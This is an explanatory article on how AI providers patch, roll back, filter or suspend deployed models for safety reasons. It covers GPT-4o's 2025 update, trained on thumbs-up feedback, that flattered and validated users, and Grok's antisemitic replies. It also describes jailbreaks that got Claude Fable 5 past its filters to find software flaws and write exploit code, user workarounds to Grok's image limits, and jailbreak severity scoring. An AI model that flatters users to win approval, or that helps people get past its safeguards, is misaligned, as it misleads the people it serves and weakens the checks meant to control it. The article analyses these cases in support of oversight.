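# Provider rights to change or suspend a deployed AI model for safety reasons

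## How a deployed model is changed, and who is affected

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make large AI models and sell access to them. The company that makes the model and runs it for others is the provider. The business that buys access and builds a product on the model is the customer, and the people who use that product are end users. The customer's software sends a request through an application programming interface (API) to the model, which runs on a remote server and returns an answer. Since the customer never holds a copy of the model, the provider can alter it, restrict it or switch it off without the customer installing anything.

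Providers use their power to change a deployed model mostly for routine upkeep. Conflict arises when a provider finds a danger in a model that businesses have already tested and built on, because the provider wants to change the model quickly while those businesses want it to stay as they tested it.

### The parts of a hosted model

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers, usually billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. New weights make a new model, even if the product keeps its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, in the year after its launch, each involving new training. If new weights turn out badly, the provider can restore the previous version, which is called a rollback. OpenAI did this in April 2025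 after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

A provider can change a deployed model's behavior without training it by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the server places before a conversation. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep final answers within 100 words unless the task needed more. Together with other prompt edits, this instruction made the assistant's coding worse. Anthropic later removed lines one at a time to measure their effect, found a 3% drop on one test, and removed the instruction four days after adding it, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The edit applied only to Anthropic's own products, so businesses that used the same models through the API were not affected.

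A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that inspects requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. When it blocks a request, the server can return a refusal or send the request to another, usually weaker, model, called a fallback. Such safeguards can be a large part of a product. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

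The router sends each request to a particular group of machines, and sometimes to a particular model. Providers often run one model on several kinds of chip, so a fault can affect only some copies. In the summer of 2025, three overlapping bugs degraded Claude's answers. InfoQ (2025) reported that one of them, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, and that another corrupted answers only on servers with one type of chip. Another component, the sampling logic, picks each next word from the probabilities the model computes.

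The provider can also remove access to a model, for one customer or for all. A temporary removal is a suspension. For example, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for every user for 19 days in June 2026, after an order from the US government. A withdrawal takes a model out of service with no promise that it will return. Requests to a withdrawn model usually fail. Google, for instance, permanently deactivates a model on its cloud platform after the model's retirement date, and a request that names it typically gets an error.

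Customers can see only some of these parts, though they will always notice a loss of access. Only the provider and its hosting partners can inspect a closed model's weights, so customers have to rely on the model's name. API customers know their system prompt because they write it. Claude app users know less about theirs. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search off, and Anthropic does not publish the others. Customers see a classifier only when it blocks something. For Fable 5, the API then returns a refusal signal with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. OpenAI runs a further check on its GPT-6 Astra model for misbehaviour during long tasks, and OpenAI's *Changelog* warns customers that this check can stop a conversation for review. The router and the sampling logic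 are close to invisible.

### Aliases and pinned versions

A customer names a model in each request, and the kind of name determines how much the model behind it can change. A pinned version is a dated copy, selected to keep the weights from changing. An alias points to whichever version the provider currently prefers. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is the pinned version from September 29, 2025, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated copy of that model.

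OpenAI changed the model behind the alias `chat-latest`, which follows the model in ChatGPT, four times between late June and late November 2026. It offers no dated version that customers could pin instead, and it recommends other models for production use. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the version behind `gemini-flash-latest`.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a pinned version. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names in 2026, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but is a pinned version. A name that looks pinned can also lead to a different model. Google made `gemini-3.7-flash` generally available on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later was sending every request for it to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Customers who had chosen the earlier model by name were then using its successor without having changed their code.

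Even when a customer pins a model version, the provider can change other parts of the system. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model name stay fixed, but reserves the right to change the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It tells customers who notice odd behaviour from a previously stable model that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a pinned model already in use, carries a watermark. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had weakened image understanding in two GPT-6 models. It kept the models' names and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests.

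In *Model comparison pages*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer accuses the company of making unannounced changes to versioned models for nearly two years, breaking applications overnight. This is a single angry post with no measurements, but a developer could hardly produce good ones, since a changed classifier, a routing fault and new weights can all look alike from outside. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own systems, at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints about Claude Code from ordinary variation in user feedback.

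### From the provider down to the end user

Many customers buy access to a model through a hosting cloud, a cloud company that resells it alongside storage and computing, rather than directly from the provider. Claude models are available from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic, and OpenAI's models became available on Amazon's Bedrock service in June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. So the usual chain runs from provider to hosting cloud to customer to end user. It is longer when a customer sells a platform on which other businesses build products.

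Each customer along this chain passes requests up toward the provider and answers back down. If the provider tightens a classifier that blocks questions about software flaws, some of the reviews from a firm that sells automated code review may be blocked. The firm's clients then get incomplete reports, and may never have known which model the firm was using. Neither the firm nor its clients can go back to the old model.

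The hosting cloud is a partial exception because it may run the model on machines it manages, so a change can reach different customers on different days. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it reopened its own services on July 1, 2026, but promised the three hosting clouds only that access would follow as quickly as possible.

Users further down the chain know less about which model version they depend on. Replit makes tools for building software with AI. In a post on its forum, *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a user who had heard that GPT-4o was about to be shut down asked whether Replit relied on a pinned version or on the alias. The user needed the answer to plan a project and could not find it alone.

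A provider can sometimes limit how many people a measure affects. Since October 2026, platforms and resellers have been able to tell Anthropic which of their own customers each request is for, so Anthropic can penalize one end customer for misuse instead of the whole organization. This helps when the danger comes from a particular person's conduct, but not when it comes from the model, because everyone is using the same one.

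### What customers and providers each need

A language model's behaviour is hard to specify in advance, so customers learn it by testing. A company building a tool to sort insurance claims, for example, will try its prompts on a large set of past claims, adjust them until the error rate is acceptable, and perhaps write that rate into its contracts with insurers. This work applies to only one version of the model. OpenAI's *API Overview* tells customers to expect behaviour to differ between versions, and recommends that they pin a version and run their own tests. A customer who has done both has a fair complaint if the behaviour changes anyway, and insurers will still hold it to any error rate it promised, whoever caused the change.

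Providers give users time to prepare for ordinary changes. Anthropic gave two months' notice before it retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026. OpenAI gave users of its older image models six months' notice, according to its *Deprecations* page.

Providers act faster when they have found a danger. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI recognised the problem and edited the system prompt that night, and the rollback that followed took about 24 hours. Anthropic has said that for the most severe jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards), it will start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Two months' notice would make little sense in such cases, because it would leave end users exposed for the whole period and attackers could learn from a public notice how long they had.

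Customers do not want a dangerous model, and they may face the first claims if it hurts someone, but they worry that a hurried fix could break harmless uses. The provider cannot test every product built on its model, so it may not learn of the damage until customers report it. In June 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique that prompted its addition. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which are central to the business of a customer whose product is a coding tool.

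### Safety changes and commercial changes

The case for acting without notice rests on danger, so the reason for a change matters. A safety change is meant to prevent harm from the model's behaviour or misuse. A commercial change serves the provider's business by cutting costs, freeing computing capacity, hindering a competitor or retiring an old product on an ordinary end-of-life date. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, citing capacity. This restricted access, as a suspension does, but no one had alleged that the models were unsafe.

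Customers cannot tell from a technical change alone why the provider made it. They get the same error message whether the provider withdrew a model because it helps people build weapons or because few customers still pay for it. Providers also make some changes for neither safety nor commercial reasons. A provider may fix a routing bug as maintenance, or suspend a model because a government orders it to, possibly over a danger the provider considers minor.

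A provider can also act for both safety and commercial reasons. Fable 5's refusal categories include cyberattacks, biology and "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic applies the last to requests that break its contractual ban on reverse engineering the model or duplicating its outputs. The ban protects Anthropic from competitors, but the company could also argue that a copy might lack the original's safeguards. OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o that fell short of its own product standards and that it also saw as a risk to people who relied on the chatbot for emotional support.

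When a provider changes a model for both safety and commercial reasons, a workable test is whether it would have made the same change, on the same day and to the same extent, had there been no danger. If so, the customer has lost its notice period for a commercial reason. The test is hard for customers to apply because the provider holds the internal test results and cost figures that would settle the question, while the customer usually has only the provider's announcement.

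## Choosing between a patch, a rollback and a withdrawal

A provider that finds a danger in a deployed model can change the model's instructions, switch off a feature, restrict some users, restore the previous version or take the model out of service. These steps differ in how fast they work, what they repair and how much they disrupt customers. The right choice depends mostly on where the fault lies and how much harm it will do while the provider prepares a more careful repair.

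*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, sets out an early framework for this choice. It focuses on catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone start a pandemic. Most earlier work on such risks dealt with testing before release. The paper argues that some dangers will appear only later, because testers cannot foresee every use and users find ways to get more out of a model than its maker did.

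"Deployment Corrections: An Incident Response Framework for Frontier AI Models" sorts corrections into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its capabilities or features, bans on particular uses, and shutdown. A provider can combine them, for instance by letting only outside auditors retrain a copy of the model for a special task. The paper does not list system-prompt edits or rollbacks separately, the two steps OpenAI used on GPT-4o. It mentions rollback mainly to raise a doubt, noting that a provider may have to withdraw earlier versions too if it is unclear whether going back would solve the problem.

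Much of the framework concerns preparation. It recommends that providers decide in advance what will trigger a correction, who can order one, and what customers will use in the meantime, and that they agree these corrections with customers by contract so that nobody first learns of them during an emergency. The framework assumes that the provider controls access, so it does not cover models whose weights anyone can download.

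### Editing the system prompt

A system-prompt edit is the quickest repair, and the provider can undo it by deleting the new lines. It works best when the model can already behave well but has been following bad instructions or lacks a good one. It does not remove a dangerous ability, and a jailbreak may get past the new instruction. An edit in the provider's own app also does not reach API customers.

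A few lines of instruction can greatly change a chatbot's behavior, as happened with Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, an update to the software around the model began giving it outdated instructions. By the next day, Grok was posting antisemitic replies and praising Hitler. xAI began investigating that morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot, according to the statement reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

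xAI's engineers removed parts of the instructions, watched how the answers changed, and traced the behaviour to three passages. These told Grok that it was not afraid to offend the politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together they led Grok to echo whatever extremism it found in a thread. xAI removed the outdated code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. It did not mention any change to the weights in its explanation.

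A week later xAI edited its prompts again, this time for its new model, Grok 4. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about such changes, picked out the important lines. One told the model to base its answers on its own analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another addressed what Willison calls "the Hitler surname problem" by telling the model not to trust what the web and X say about its identity. Edits like these are narrow because each covers a fault that someone has already seen, and xAI said that it expected to make more. But xAI published the changes online, where anyone could read them line by line, which customers of a closed model can rarely do.

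### Limiting a feature or a group of users

A provider can restrict what a model does without changing the model itself. It can filter certain outputs, stop the model from browsing the web or using other software, or reduce the amount of text the model can handle at once. If the provider has already built the controls, it can impose and lift these limits quickly. A product built around a restricted feature may stop working until the provider restores it, though customers who never used the feature will notice no change.

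A provider can also keep the feature but restrict who uses it, either by blocking known offenders or, more drastically, by blocking everyone except a list of approved customers. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the second approach with an invented company that raises the number of requests users can make each hour. Its customers start running the model as an autonomous agent, and some of these agents are used in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old hourly limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services and energy firms, which it can exempt only because it had approved them before the incident. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits.

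In January 2026 xAI tried both kinds of limit on Grok, with poor results at first. Researchers had found that Grok was producing thousands of sexualized images of real people per hour without their consent, according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). On January 9 xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers. DW reported that this was meant to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. But subscribers could still make the same images, and TechSpot (2026) pointed out that nonpaying users could still generate images in the separate Grok app. Critics called the measure insulting and ineffective.

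On January 14, X announced a feature limit for all users, including subscribers. Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and it would not generate such images in places where they are illegal. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the block was not yet working, and TechSpot noted reports that users could easily get around it.

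The first measure was misdirected because the feature itself was the problem, regardless of who used it. The second measure addressed the feature but, if the reports were correct, did not work reliably when X announced it.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI has described its rollback of GPT-4o in unusual detail, including the mistakes that led to it. The fault began in training. In the last stage, the model answers many prompts, reward signals rate the answers, and the training process makes highly rated answers more likely. Separate signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

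For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update also included changes meant to make better use of memory and bring in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI initially assessed that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

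OpenAI then tested the new version in several ways. The results were generally good in offline tests, which are fixed sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation. They were also generally good in the A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and OpenAI compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

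Another weakness of the A/B test was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new signal had trained the model to improve. A model that has learned to please people will probably score well on a test of whether they are pleased, so the good result was weak evidence that the update was safe.

OpenAI's expert testers, employees who spend a long time talking with each new model before launch, came closest to catching the problem. Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

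The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all of ChatGPT on Friday, April 25. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the next two days. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt. It said the edit was meant to remove much of the harm, but it published no measurement of how well the edit worked. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Some users therefore had the flattering version for about five days, the last day or two with the edited prompt.

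A rollback suited this case because a single update had introduced the fault. The same people had been using the previous version a few days earlier, and hardly anyone had had time to build on the new one. The rollback also removed the update's improvements. After several months a rollback is harder, because customers have adjusted their prompts to the new version and going back breaks those adjustments, just as an unannounced update would. A rollback also doesn't remove a danger that the older version shares, and a jailbreak can easily work on both versions.

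Afterwards, OpenAI changed its rules for approving a release. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, as the risk of serious misuse already could. OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and release some updates to volunteers first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so it also promised to announce even small updates to ChatGPT's models and list their known limitations.

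The rule about testers' impressions matters most here, since it would have applied directly to the April decision. It is also the hardest for outsiders to enforce, because only OpenAI knows what its testers said.

### Taking the model out of service

Withdrawing a model stops all the harm it does through the provider's service, but users also lose its useful functions there. A provider can withdraw a model even if it cannot work out why the model is dangerous or cannot block attacks as fast as they appear.

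Companies have withdrawn new products quickly. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release because of its toxic posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that made up facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. They worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model once it is part of many other products. Customers may leave for a competitor, and a cautious provider could lose business to a reckless one. They add that in some industries a sudden shutdown could itself cause deaths.

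They therefore consider whether a provider could keep a dangerous model running for a few trusted customers. In one of their hypothetical cases, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters on another company's model. That company decides against keeping access open for approved customers because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts and continue the attack. It withdraws its model for everyone and helps customers whose work is critical to safety move to weaker systems or human staff. It restores service after retraining and testing its defences.

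A provider can reverse most withdrawals, as Anthropic did when it restored Fable 5 after 19 days. The exception is decommissioning, in which the provider destroys the model's weights and data. An emergency hardly ever requires this, since cutting off access already stops customers from using the model. Restoring a model does not undo the withdrawal's effects on customers, and a firm that has spent two weeks moving its product to another provider may not come back.

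### Scoring a jailbreak

OpenAI had no agreed scale for how bad the flattery was. Until recently there was none for jailbreaks either, so providers struggled to decide whether a newly reported one called for a filter change next month or an emergency measure the same night. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria. Two describe what an attacker gains, and two describe how soon the technique could cause real harm.

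The table applies them to a hypothetical finding. A security researcher discovers that a long, carefully staged conversation gets a model to write working attack code for one family of flaws in web software. Other public models can find these flaws but cannot reliably write the code. The technique usually takes many attempts, and the researcher has told only the provider.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Invented finding |
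|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up experts | Fairly high: it saves a specialist real work that no other model can do |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack | Middling: one family of flaws, but many websites |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Low |
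| Discoverability | It takes specialist knowledge to find, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | It is already public | Zero, for now |

The total is moderate. The provider needs to fix the vulnerability, but it has time to test a new filter before applying it to all users and little reason to switch the model off. A rollback would probably not help, because the conversation might work on the previous version too.

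The score can change overnight even if the model stays the same. If someone posts the conversation online, discoverability goes from zero to the maximum, and the case for acting immediately becomes much stronger. If a competitor releases a model that writes the same code for anyone who asks, the capability gain disappears. Anthropic's fuller draft from July 2026 illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw. Since public models keep improving, a restriction that was justified when the provider imposed it may no longer be justified months later, and a customer can reasonably ask the provider to score the jailbreak again.

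The July draft turns the four scores into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from 0 (information only) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level. The assessor can raise the level, for example when no fix will be available soon or when combining the jailbreak with another makes it more dangerous, but cannot lower it. This is sensible for security but less welcome to a customer who thinks the formula's rating is too high.

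Anthropic said it would use the scores to decide how to respond, but it promised immediate countermeasures only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It was also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the large middle range of severity, where most disputes with customers are likely to arise, the proposal does not specify whether to expect a filter, a feature limit or a suspension.

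A more basic difficulty is that the provider does the scoring. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he complains that the companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set the timetable for fixes alone and do not guarantee that they will act. Published criteria would at least give both sides something specific to argue about, but a provider can still choose which rival models to use as the baseline for capability gain, and that choice can decide the result. Anthropic had its own interest here. In the announcement proposing the criteria, it also argued that much weaker models could match what the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 suspension had revealed, which would mean a very low score on the first criterion.

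In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, took up the idea and proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for flaws in ordinary software. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). If several companies shared a scale, it would be harder for one of them to choose a baseline that suits it.

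Neither proposal would have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when GPT-4o was flattering users in response to ordinary questions, not jailbreaks. There is still no comparable scale for that kind of fault.

### What safety frameworks promise after release

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks explaining how they handle the most serious risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), these frameworks share several steps: the company names the main risks, sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if it has. Most of this concerns whether to release a model. For example, OpenAI commits in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A customer can learn little from that commitment about what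 OpenAI will do if it discovers a year after release that it had not reduced those risks enough.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, goes further. CIO Dive reported that it responds to disclosure rules in California and cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework describes an incident response plan in which staff assess how severe a problem is, contain it, look for the root cause and work on a lasting solution. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. However, the section on incidents doesn't mention rollback or withdrawal, and it sets no deadline for containing a danger or telling customers about it, only for reporting to the authorities.

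Under its framework, OpenAI records before releasing a model why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. These conditions are close to what O'Brien and colleagues call triggers. If customers could see them, they would have some idea of what might lead OpenAI to restrict the model and could prepare for it. The framework does not commit OpenAI to showing customers the conditions or to taking any particular step when one occurs.

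Compared with the 2023 recommendations, OpenAI has promised to have a process but has not said publicly which correction it would use for which danger. There are reasonable arguments for leaving this open. A provider that committed to a rollback in advance might find that the older version had the same fault, and attackers could learn from a fixed rule how far they can go before the provider reacts. Neither argument applies to telling customers promptly what has changed or to arranging a substitute model before they need one, both of which *Deployment Corrections* recommends.

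### Whether a hurried fix can be worse than the fault

Customers often object that a hurried fix may do more damage than the fault it repairs, and some evidence supports them. The GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's formal tests and still went wrong, and a repair written over a weekend gets less testing than that. A system-prompt edit is the mildest corrective step, but it can affect every answer the model gives. Three passages of instruction were enough to make Grok repeat hate speech, and a word limit made Claude Code worse at programming for four days.

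Some steps are riskier than others. New weights, new instructions and new filters introduce behaviour that nobody has seen at full scale. A rollback restores a version with a known record, so its risks lie mostly in the switch itself, which took OpenAI a day. Removing a feature rarely makes the model behave in a new way, although it may break software that depends on that feature. The objection is therefore strongest against retraining a model under time pressure and weakest against rolling back a bad update after a few days.

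A rushed fix can also do too little. The January restrictions on Grok, for example, left obvious ways around them. An incomplete fix is still better than none unless it persuades people that the problem is over. With Grok, critics and reporters noticed the gaps within days.

Delaying a fix also does harm, and a provider can sometimes estimate how much. At Nolan's figure of thousands of images an hour, each extra day of testing would have meant tens of thousands more sexualized pictures of real people. A crude filter that also refused some innocent beach photographs would have done much less harm. For a minor jailbreak that reveals nothing a weaker model would not, more testing is the better choice, and a customer whose product breaks because of a rushed filter has good reason to be angry.

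In April 2025, OpenAI avoided much of this dilemma by first making an edit that it could finish in one night and easily remove, then taking a day over the more thorough repair. A provider can handle other faults in the same order, putting a temporary limit in place while it tests a better solution. Customers risk being left with the temporary limit, because nobody at the provider has an urgent reason to remove it once the danger has passed. O'Brien and colleagues treat recovery as a separate stage, in which the provider restores service safely, looks for the root cause and offers customers a remedy.

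## Tightening filters on a model in use

A provider can make a deployed model refuse more requests by tightening the safety classifiers around it, without retraining the model or rewriting its instructions. This also affects customers with pinned versions.

A classifier typically scores each request on how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks every request that scores above a threshold. The provider can quickly lower the threshold to catch more harmful requests, but this also blocks more harmless ones (false positives). The provider can also retrain the classifier to recognise something it used to miss, which takes longer but can reduce both missed harmful requests and false positives.

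### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, and it calls these requests the safety margin. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders ask for. The safety margin covers further requests that are probably harmless but carry a small chance of danger. Someone who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only this margin, where answers do little damage. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model.

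The filters did well in early tests. In one that Anthropic described at launch, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, and the model complied with none of them, even when the partner added publicly known jailbreaks. But the filters also interfered with ordinary work. Osmani, a software engineer, complained that the system had sent a request for a clinical-trial statistics calculator to a weaker Opus model for no good reason. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised Fable 5 but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

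Falling back to a weaker model makes a false positive less disruptive. When a classifier blocked a request in Anthropic's own apps in June, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, so the user got a somewhat weaker answer rather than none. This works when the danger comes from capabilities only the stronger model has, but it offers little protection against dangers that both models share.

### What a stricter filter costs

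Harmful requests are rare, so even a small rise in a filter's false-positive rate can block far more harmless requests than the tighter filter stops harmful ones. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful. If the provider tightens the filter so that it detects 99% of harmful requests instead of 90%, but blocks 2% of harmless requests instead of 0.5%, the filter will block 18 more harmful requests and about 15,000 more harmless ones.

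| | Old filter | New filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped, of 200 | 180 | 198 | 18 more |
| Harmless requests blocked, of 999,800 | 4,999 | 19,996 | 14,997 more |
| Share of all blocked requests that are harmful | 3.5% | 1.0% | |

The new filter stops 18 more harmful requests than the old one but also blocks about 15,000 more harmless ones, or about 833 for each harmful request stopped. If each false positive takes a developer two minutes to deal with, developers lose about 500 hours of work. That loss is well worth accepting if even one of the 18 requests would have led to an attack on a hospital, but not if they asked only for something a search engine would have supplied. The result also depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If there were 2,000 of them instead of 200, the new filter would stop 180 more than the old one and block about 83 additional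 harmless requests for each.

A filter can also affect some customers much more than the average fallback rate suggests. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, but *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* charted a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test. The filter may trigger all day for a customer who sells security reviews and never for one who writes marketing copy. Customers therefore need to measure the rate on their own requests and measure it again after each change.

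### The safeguard users could not see

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said in the launch announcement that requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one) might go to Opus 4.8, and that users would see a notice each time this happened. Anthropic disclosed another safeguard only in the system card, a 319-page safety document. It applied to requests for help developing frontier AI models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models.

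The original passage, reproduced in Willison (2026), said that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would answer the request itself, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective. The passage gave three example methods: changing the prompt, adding numbers to the model's internal calculations to steer its answers, and attaching a small set of extra trained weights. The last method comes close to changing the model, because a customer who triggered it would be using the original weights plus the extra ones, under the same model name.

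Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The 5% figure was for the visible fallbacks and counted sessions rather than traffic. A session can contain many requests and is counted if even one is blocked, so 5% of sessions may be a much smaller share of requests.

Press accounts confused the two mechanisms. Tech Jack Solutions' *Anthropic Reverses Fable 5's Hidden Safety Policy* described a silent fallback to Opus 4.8 and applied the 5% figure to it. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also described quiet rerouting to a lesser model. The hidden safeguard involved no other model, which was part of the problem, because there was no switch to notice. Engadget's article also reported that the documentation did not disclose the restriction. The system card did disclose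 it, though few customers would have found it there.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters, even oversensitive ones. But Lambert complained that Anthropic was misleading its users, and asked why there was no classifier that openly downgraded AI research requests. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

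It is hard to tell whether the safeguard was a safety change or a commercial one. Anthropic said it worried about speeding up rivals who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. In the same passage, it pointed out that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the technology would advance anyway and power would become more unequal. His objection is a good reply to the claim that the restriction slows AI down, but a weaker one to the worry about rivals' safeguards. That worry, however, depends on Anthropic's judgement that its own safeguards are better.

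Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, with the API giving a reason for the refusal. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) records the revision on June 11. The restriction itself remained. Willison welcomed the openness but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

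### The classifier added before Fable 5 returned

Anthropic next tightened the filters during the June suspension. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. These findings led to the government's order. Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that stops this technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts routine coding more often.

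Anthropic quantified the benefit but did not give a false-positive rate, so customers could not do the calculation in the invented example above. The 99% figure also covers only one technique, not all harmful cybersecurity requests.

Anthropic said the technique had reached only the safety margin and involved routine defensive work. If so, the new classifier prevented few attacks or none, while interrupting developers more often. In return, developers got access to the model, since the added safeguards were, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, part of Anthropic's agreement with the government. Nobody asked customers whether they accepted that exchange, but those whose products needed Fable 5 probably would have.

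Within days of Fable 5's return on July 1, some users reported that it had become worse, with coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions blocked. The coding restrictions fit what Anthropic had announced. The blocked biology questions are harder to explain, since the new classifier dealt with cybersecurity and Anthropic had blocked almost all biology requests since launch. These users may have encountered the older biology filter for the first time.

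### Narrowing a filter afterwards

Biology is one area where a provider can make a filter more precise. Much legitimate biology research looks dangerous. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic could not distinguish such work from weapons research reliably enough by June, so it blocked nearly everything rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months.

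Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes how the company then revised its classifier, which learns from written rules about which content to allow and which to block. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training examples from the rules, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and school-level biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions.

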